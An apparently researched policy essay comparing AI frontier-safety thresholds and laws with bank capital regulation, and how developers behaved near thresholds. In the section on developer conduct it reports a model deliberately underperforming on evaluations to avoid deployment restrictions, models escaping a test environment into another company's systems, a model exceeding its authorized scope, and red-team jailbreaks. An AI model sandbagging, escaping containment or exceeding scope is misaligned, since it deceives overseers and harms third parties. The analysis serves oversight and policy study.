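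New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

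A size trigger is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of danger. The developers of two models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations have the same duties even if one model could help to build a weapon and the other could not. A developer may also plan to stay just below the threshold, as some banks do. So far the duties above it are mostly to test, document and report, which a company with half a billion dollars of revenue can afford, so the incentive to stay small is probably weaker than it was for banks approaching $50 billion in assets.

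### Where a result has legal consequences

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand measures to reduce that risk, and it can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

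These powers come closest to the Federal Reserve's old power to reject a capital plan. The Commission may act on a bad result, but it does not have to, whatever the score, and the Act does not list the results that would justify a recall. A provider can also offer its own remedies in talks with the Commission, which may then make them binding. This resembles the second chance banks had in 2013 and 2014 to reduce their planned payouts before the Federal Reserve's final decision.

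Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories agree to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and to state in advance which tiers they would accept. They may continue with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta declined. The Code requires signatories to have a stopping point but lets them choose the tiers and margin that determine it.

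California takes a similar approach with a smaller penalty. A developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it applies safeguards based on its assessments. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent in the EU. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Bank B in the earlier example could not rewrite its capital requirement to avoid the consequences of being 0.2 points over the line.

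A law that enforces companies' promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to make the promise in a separate document. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with statutes such as SB 53. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that maps its practices to the Californian law and the EU Code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as a foundation that includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", and applies only the relevant parts.

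States may therefore be unable to enforce a commitment to halt at Critical, or to delay when Anthropic is far ahead. An attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy is part of the framework, or that the company has misled the public about following it, since SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. No reported case has settled the point. The two-document arrangement also has a reasonable defense, because a company fined for every ambitious goal it missed would soon stop setting such goals.

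### Bills and the White House accord

Two bills would give evaluation results more legal effect. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defense. A good result would have reduced the developer's liability, but developers could still have released a model that failed. Developers would have chosen and presumably paid their certifiers, so lenient certifiers would have attracted more customers. To counter this, the bill would have let the state revoke a certifier's license.

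The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming result and still release the model. The department would have to propose to Congress a permanent system, which might include licensing and could introduce a required score.

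In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It attaches no consequence to an evaluation result, and an auditor who found a dangerous model could report it but not block its release. The accord's practical value probably depends on how much the auditors can see and whether they may publish what they see.

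Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with encouraging companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and outlines five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Scripps News reports that he would also make testing by government agencies or third parties mandatory and extend risk assessment to models that companies use only internally. Covering internal models matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both identify serious risks that arise inside the company before any customer has access, when rules about release do not yet apply.

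The table sets out the four parts of each rule and its legal force. "Size" and "result" show which kind of trigger applies.

| Rule | Measure | Trigger | Consequence | Who can waive it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company's overall case about a model's abilities | Result: one of four thresholds | Safeguards and reports; delay only at the automated-research threshold and only in some competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Voluntary |
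| OpenAI, High | Automated tests, then expert judgment | Result: High in any of three capabilities | Security, and usually safeguards before release | OpenAI's leadership | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same | Result: Critical in any of the three | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Early-warning tests and a wider assessment | Result: a Critical Capability Level | Safety case review before launch, and before some internal use | The company's governance bodies | Voluntary |
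| EU AI Act, duties | Computing operations in training | Size: above 10²⁵, or designation | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Commission, if the provider shows that its model is an exception | Binding |
| EU AI Act, enforcement | The Commission's own evaluation | Result: serious concern about systemic risk | Commission may require safeguards; it may also restrict or recall a model | Commission, which need not act | Binding, with fines up to 3% of turnover |
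| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers the signatory defines | Result: risk the signatory finds unacceptable | No further development or release until it is acceptable | The signatory in the first instance | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Computing operations and revenue, then the developer's own tests | Size: above 10²⁶ and $500 million; results count through the developer's framework | Publish a framework and follow it, report on models and incidents | The developer, by publishing a changed framework | Binding, up to $1 million per violation |
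| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar, with 72-hour incident reports | The developer, in a similar way | Binding |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Computing operations in training | Size: above 10²⁶ | No release without taking part in federal testing | No waiver based on the result | Not law |
| White House accord | None | A company's signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Any signatory | Voluntary |

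## How have AI developers acted when a model neared a threshold?

In three well-documented cases, Anthropic and OpenAI treated a model as over a threshold because they could not show that it was under. Pakistani taxpayers and American banks, by contrast, tended to stop just below a costly threshold. AI developers who did the same would release models that scored slightly under a threshold and treat them as harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI have a more mixed record on the obligations that could have stopped a model altogether.

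| Date | Model | Result | Rule in force | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the weapons threshold | Stronger protections unless the model is clearly below | Released it with the protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High in biology | Safeguards before release at High | Released it as if it were High |
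| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed all three cyber screening tests, High unconfirmed | Safeguards before release at High | Released it as if it were High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Added safeguards and restricted the strongest cyber functions |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The levels rate a model's abilities, not its obedience | Shelved the release |

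### Three models rated up

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. The protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy also required these protections for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

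The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet access, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table compares Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested alongside it.

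| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% below the threshold, over 80% above it | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

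Opus 4 stayed under the limit in the planning trial, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent, the ratio would have reached the limit of 2.8. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have made that difference.

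The upper line had a worse flaw, which was that nobody could reach it. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, pointed out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent, an impossible score. Someone apparently answering for Anthropic conceded there that the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said the company measured uplift in several ways. In another virology test, the line was the experts' average score, and Anthropic's previous model had already passed it without triggering ASL-3. Anthropic evidently treated each line as one piece of evidence.

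The scores may not have decided the matter, because after launching the previous model Anthropic had resolved to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model even if it had not established that they were needed. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and expected to need practice with them.

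OpenAI made a similar choice on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the model as High in biology, meaning able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported mixed results. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required deep searches of the scientific literature, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But it scored below the median expert at fixing laboratory protocols, and outside experts found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

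OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the company argued that gains that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry about one of its biology tests and called the problem "frog-boiling". A developer that compares each model only with the one before it may never identify when the threshold was crossed.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, presented the early rating as an example for other developers. A more skeptical commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls for a High model were in place, and that outsiders would have had little way to check such a claim.

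The third case involved more explicit tests. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as the first to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three screening tests: hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

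OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* each described their model, the two previous Codex releases, as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High. The scores suggest that OpenAI was not steering its models to stay just below that threshold, even though two in a row fell there. Those two models solved 60 and then 53 percent of the simulated network attacks, and the next solved 80 percent. OpenAI had also predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold, which a company hoping to stay under it would have little reason to announce.

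OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating but did not. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed less uncertainty than the system card, calling the model the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

A model's score can also fall below a threshold without any effort by the developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on deployment. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, so refusing does not lower the score, but this does not correct for deliberately wrong answers.

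### What an early rating costs and saves

When a developer gives a model a higher risk rating, the main drawbacks are added computing and inconvenienced customers. Anthropic expected its filters to add a moderate amount of computing and said that some false alarms were inevitable. OpenAI published figures for the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 89 percent of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct, which is about three false alarms for each correct flag. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, so these figures do not show how often the monitor affected real customers.

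According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent suspicious requests to an older, less cyber-capable model and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Customers who often used sensitive functions had to verify their identity to keep using them.

Releasing a model with safeguards before testing is complete mainly saves time. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month, testing would take two months, and the safeguards would cost $5 million a month in computing and lost customers. Holding the model back for testing would forgo $200 million of early revenue, as much as the safeguards would cost over 40 months. These figures are invented, but the safeguards would also cost less than waiting for a wide range of other values.

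A company in a hurry therefore has a commercial reason to give its model a higher risk rating, as long as it already has the safeguards that rating requires. That motive fits all three cases as well as caution does. Because both motives lead to the same action, telling them apart requires looking at cases where the higher rating would have delayed or stopped something.

Early ratings have also tended to last. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but its current policy is to maintain or improve its present protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gives GPT-5 the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent, and later models in the series kept it. If the first rating was premature, users faced some unnecessary restrictions, but those restrictions would have become more justified as the models improved.

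The public benefit of a cautious rating depends on how well the safeguards work. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections. They found six that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed its own in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks were not serious enough to delay the launch, because it could fix them and had other defenses, such as monitoring accounts. After giving the model a cautious rating, OpenAI still had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and it had no comparable numerical test for that decision.

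### The safeguard OpenAI said did not apply

OpenAI handled doubt differently for its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex. At the High level in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI monitored employees' use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe.

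In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also wrote that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that properly.

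Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard its framework required. The group argued this also violated SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but agreed the wording was ambiguous.

The clarification came with the first model to which the requirement could have applied, when a company would be most tempted to find an exception. Restricting its own engineers' use of its best programming model would probably have hurt OpenAI more than filtering some customers' requests. Careless drafting is also a plausible explanation, since ambiguities often go unnoticed until someone has to apply a policy.

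### Astra and the Critical level

The dispute grew more serious in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which its framework calls for a halt to development. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition supported them. But he noted that it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not qualify.

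OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical and pointed to a review that was still under way. It had a much stronger incentive to avoid a Critical rating than a High one, because a Critical rating meant a halt. That incentive may have been why it did not answer, but it may also have been waiting to find out what had happened.

Two weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On August 18, OpenAI gave the attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for strengthening safeguards during training as well as before release.

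On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these protections could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task run by software connected directly to the model would stop.

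OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough for a High rating. The Critical rating came 25 days after that statement, when the safeguards for release were nearly ready. OpenAI may have postponed the rating until it no longer required a halt, although it did stop some development before then. It paused training runs aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28, which a company trying only to escape the rule would not have done.

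The restricted release turned what looked like an all-or-nothing rule into a graded one. Most customers got the model without its strongest cyber functions, and a small group of testers got more access. This is a reasonable response when the danger comes from customers misusing the model. But OpenAI wrote the safeguard requirements for Astra in the same weeks it was preparing to launch the model, so meeting them is weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate than meeting a standard fixed in advance would have been.

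In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was the strongest consequence in these cases, but it followed from a result outside the framework's High and Critical capability levels, neither of which required it.

The difference may be due to the remedy available, since OpenAI can limit who uses a dangerous hacking tool, but vetting customers does not help much if the model itself exceeds its instructions. The commercial stakes were also lower, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI could more easily do without an incremental successor than its flagship. After the July attack, another model acting outside its limits would also have been unusually damaging to the company's reputation.

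### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic changed its rule before it had to pause for any model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a general promise, which Anthropic summarized in its 2025 report on ASL-3 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. The current text keeps only the conditional delays at the automated-research threshold.

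Anthropic previously promised not to deploy a model that crossed a weapons threshold until protections were strong enough. It no longer makes that promise, though it may still hold such a model back.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. Version 3.0 also puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, a reader's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under that version. The Opus 4 trial shows why Anthropic might want this change, since one of the trial's thresholds was impossible to reach and another was within the noise.

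But unreliable thresholds do not explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its promise to pause. Under the old policy, it could already respond to doubt by applying the stronger protections, as it had for Opus 4. So the case for withdrawing the promise depends on the argument about competition. The weakness of that argument is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by stopping.

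Critics accused Anthropic of revising a commitment just as it came due. In 2023 the company committed to defining ASL-4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the policy updated on May 14, 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model that month. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

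The reply is accurate about the text, but it also concedes the critics' larger point, that the company can release itself from a promise by amending it. Anthropic may have found it harder than expected to describe protections against abilities no model yet had. Its conduct since February does not suggest that it wanted to abandon pauses altogether. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, a step its policy left to its discretion. It seems to have wanted to decide for itself when to stop, which gives outsiders less assurance than a promise would.

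### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the 2025 clause that lets it lower its requirements after a rival's unsafe release, and it did not rely on the clause in the cases above. It defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, and it responded to Astra by adding more safeguards. OpenAI said Astra was the first model from any developer to pose a Critical cyber risk, so it had no rival's release to cite. In February it had also shown that it could narrow a requirement by clarifying what it meant, a step that requires no evidence about other developers under the framework.

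The clause may matter more when combined with Anthropic's new terms. If a third company came close to automating AI research and could not show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic's promise to delay would no longer apply. If that company then released the model without safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. Each policy is defensible as a response to a careless competitor, but together they let one such company loosen the commitments of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

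### Are models bunching below the compute thresholds?

No one appears to have measured whether developers keep models just below 10²⁵ training operations, where the EU's strictest duties begin, or 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) advises against pure cliff triggers, which impose duties all at once at a threshold, partly because developers can game them. Its argument is based on how such rules work rather than on a count of models.

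A count would be difficult because developers often don't disclose how many operations they used to train a model, whereas banks report their assets every quarter. If outsiders could estimate a total only to within a factor of two, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations could appear anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, on either side of the EU's threshold. Few companies train at this scale, and totals can jump several-fold between model generations, so only a handful of models would fall near either threshold, as with the banks near $700 billion.

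The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably also weak for the leading developers, because a company that wants the most capable model cannot stop at 10²⁵ operations to avoid some testing and paperwork. Bunching just below the threshold, if it occurs, is more likely among companies a step behind, which could still sell a slightly smaller model and whose compliance costs are larger relative to revenue.

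Researchers could use the Cleveland Fed's method to check whether developers stay below a threshold to avoid a law's requirements, comparing the distribution of training totals before and after each law took effect. They would also need to account for cost, since smaller models are cheaper to train and run, and some developers would have stayed below the threshold without any law.

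## Should AI obligations rise by degrees or switch at a line?

Mehta advises against duties that arrive all at once at a threshold, and has worked out a possible graduated rule for AI in some detail. His plan appears to borrow more from bank regulation than any other so far. A developer would measure how much damage a model could do, how thoroughly people have tested it and how steadily it behaves under pressure, and would have to apply stronger controls as those measures got worse.

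Mehta's plan starts with the models that developers use inside their own companies, because staff usually get the most capable models first and most existing law applies only once a product is on the market. A second phase would cover releases to customers. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies he would put in charge has a mandate to require developers to report AI incidents.

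### Three measures in place of a capital ratio

Effective Compute-at-Risk does the job of risk-weighted assets. A bank counts each loan in proportion to its riskiness, and Mehta counts each computing operation used in training in proportion to what the model is free to do. He multiplies the total by two factors between 0 and 1:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy is 1 for the most independent system in the industry, which has unrestricted tools, a long memory and broad network access. Reach is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect if it went wrong, compared with the most widely deployed model. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach, counts as 10²⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

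Multiplying capability by reach has the awkward result that a very capable model in a sealed environment scores almost zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability and recalculate whenever a developer connects a model to something new. This precaution is sensible because, until the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment, an assessor would probably have given them a very low reach.

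Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leader causes a different problem. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the autonomy factor of every existing model halves, and the controls on those models could loosen even though they are as dangerous as before. Mehta counts this as an advantage because the measure keeps up with the industry. A relative measure makes sense for ranking companies, as regulators rank banks by systemic importance, but less sense for deciding how tightly to guard a particular model.

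Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by scores for its independence from the developer and its access to the model. The access score is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for the ability to retrain it, 0.4 for generous use through an interface, and 0.2 for ordinary outside use. Outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff, so a raw total of hours can make the testing look more rigorous than it was.

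The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

### Model X

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary Model X, which a company trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses as a research assistant for about 400 of its researchers. An assessor puts its autonomy at 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot install software by itself. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. Only employees use it, but it can write to a pipeline that feeds the company's live products.

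The best estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta bases the controls on the top of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. A company that discloses less gets wider ranges and therefore stricter controls.

The hours come from three teams:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
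| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X does badly on all the measures:

| Measure | Model X | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk, best estimate | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Below the strictest tier |
| Compute-at-Risk, cautious bound | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | In the strictest tier |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | 1,000 | 412 short |
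| Robustness score | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 short |

The company would have to isolate the model from most of its network and suspend its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit. It could not give the model more users or tools. It would also have to arrange independent testing before anyone reconsidered the tier, and that testing would add to the weighted hours.

The hours measure gives the company a reason to improve even when it is not near a line. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the 412-hour shortfall. The safety institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 with full access. The company can therefore make up the shortfall fastest by giving outsiders fuller access, which is presumably what Mehta wants.

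The tier edge at 5 × 10²⁵ is less satisfactory. If the assessor's upper estimate of reach were 0.20, Model X would score 5.1 × 10²⁵ and fall in the strictest tier. At 0.19, it would score 4.8 × 10²⁵ and fall outside it. Nobody can judge reach to a hundredth, so the proposal still has the cliff effect it was partly meant to avoid.

The example also shows how hard it would be for a company to know which disclosure would help. Mehta attributes Model X's high tier to the company's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy. But if the company had disclosed everything and the assessor had settled on 0.70 for autonomy, the upper bound would still have been 5.25 × 10²⁵, so the uncertainty about reach alone is enough to put the model in that tier.

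Mehta says that all the thresholds are illustrative and that a pilot would have to set them from evidence. The same is true of the weights. If the company's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would have been 1,008 hours and Model X would have passed. The example also has no formula that ties the strength of a control to the size of a shortfall. A model with 999 hours would fail the test for hours just as Model X does. Because the controls come in blocks even though the measures vary continuously, the scheme resembles the tiered rules that some regulators apply to banks more than the stress capital buffer.

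Companies would also try to influence the numbers. Banks reduce their risk-weighted assets by choosing favorable assumptions for their internal risk models, and international standards now prevent those models from bringing the total below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. Mehta wants an equivalent for AI, in which companies would follow common rules for assigning the factors, publish both their own figure and the standard one, and face audits with penalties for serious misreporting. An auditor would still have to decide how autonomous an AI model is, which is harder to determine from records than the size of a mortgage book.

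### What a bank can pay with

Bank capital gives firms a common unit for meeting their obligations, and AI safeguards have no equivalent. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether the loss comes from credit cards, office buildings or a fraud that nobody foresaw, so the supervisor does not need to know which loss will come. Mehta's three measures are in weighted operations, weighted hours and a score between 0 and 1, and there is no rate for converting one into another. Safeguards also cannot replace one another as dollars can, because a thousand hours of red-teaming will not stop a thief from copying the model. Mehta concedes that nobody can audit an AI company's safety "capital" as accountants audit a balance sheet.

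Expected harm is the nearest candidate for a common unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. It then adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through an interface counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less, and publishing the model itself can count as more. On the paper's central assumptions, a model at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would stay under $1 billion of added harm a year only if its exposure were no more than about 1.5 percent of the public-access level, which implies roughly $67 billion a year from full public access.

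This does express the danger in dollars. But the estimate starts from the annual cost of cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the permitted exposure could range from about 7.5 percent down to 0.75 percent. Anterola and colleagues describe the remaining inputs as illustrative guesses. To meet its obligation by vetting customers, a developer would have to prove that vetting cut exposure by 98.5 percent. That would require data on how often impostors get through, how often users evade monitoring and how many accounts thieves take over. Until someone has such data, estimates of expected harm can help decide where a rule should begin, but not how many more safeguards a slightly worse score should require.

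### The case for degrees

Test results are noisy, so when obligations switch at a single line, chance can decide whether they apply. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which shows only that its true success rate probably lies between 3 and 56 percent. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in one report and 6 of 10 in a later one. The later evaluation may have been better at eliciting the model's abilities, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. A rule that required heavy safeguards at a success rate of 50 percent would have applied to the model only after the second result.

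Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after trivial changes in wording. Under a graduated rule, an error of this kind usually has smaller consequences, and the next test can correct it.

Obligations that rise by degrees also spread the incentive to improve across the range of risk. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. If there is only one threshold, a developer whose model is far above it gains nothing by making the model somewhat safer, as the example of the notch in safeguard costs showed.

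Heavier penalties can make a rule harder to enforce. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) pointed out that courts require more certainty to convict when the penalty is heavier, so a maximum penalty for every offense can lead to fewer convictions and more crime. Economists had earlier reasoned that an authority could inspect rarely and punish every offense it found as heavily as possible, since inspections cost money and fines do not. Andreoni concluded instead that the penalty should rise with the severity of the offense.

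In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) tested the idea on 192 participants in a German university laboratory. Some could steal money meant for charity, and others acted as judges. The money sometimes disappeared by chance, so when it was missing, judges could not be certain it had been stolen. Judges punished less often when the fine was high and the evidence was poor. They worried far more about fining an innocent person than about letting a thief go, and about a fifth of them never punished anyone.

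The judges' reasoning also applies to a regulator with a worrying test result. Suppose that stopping a dangerous model would prevent $1 billion of harm, and that the regulator considers a dollar of cost wrongly imposed on a developer three times as bad as a dollar of harm it fails to prevent. It will act if $1 billion multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous is at least three times the cost of the measure multiplied by the chance that the model is safe.

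| Measure | Cost to the developer | How likely danger must be before the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $50 million | 13% |
| Vetted customers only | $500 million | 60% |
| Ban on release | $2 billion | 86% |

These invented figures favor monitoring because they assume it prevents as much harm as a ban. If it prevented only half as much, the regulator would need to be 23 percent sure before requiring it, still far less sure than for a ban. A regulator that can only ban models will let many doubtful ones through. OpenAI's readiness to rate models High, and its slower move to the Critical rating that required a halt, are at least consistent with this.

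Some enforcement agencies already escalate by degrees. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed this approach, known as the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the base by explaining the rule and trying to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and at the top to criminal penalties or the loss of a license, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020).

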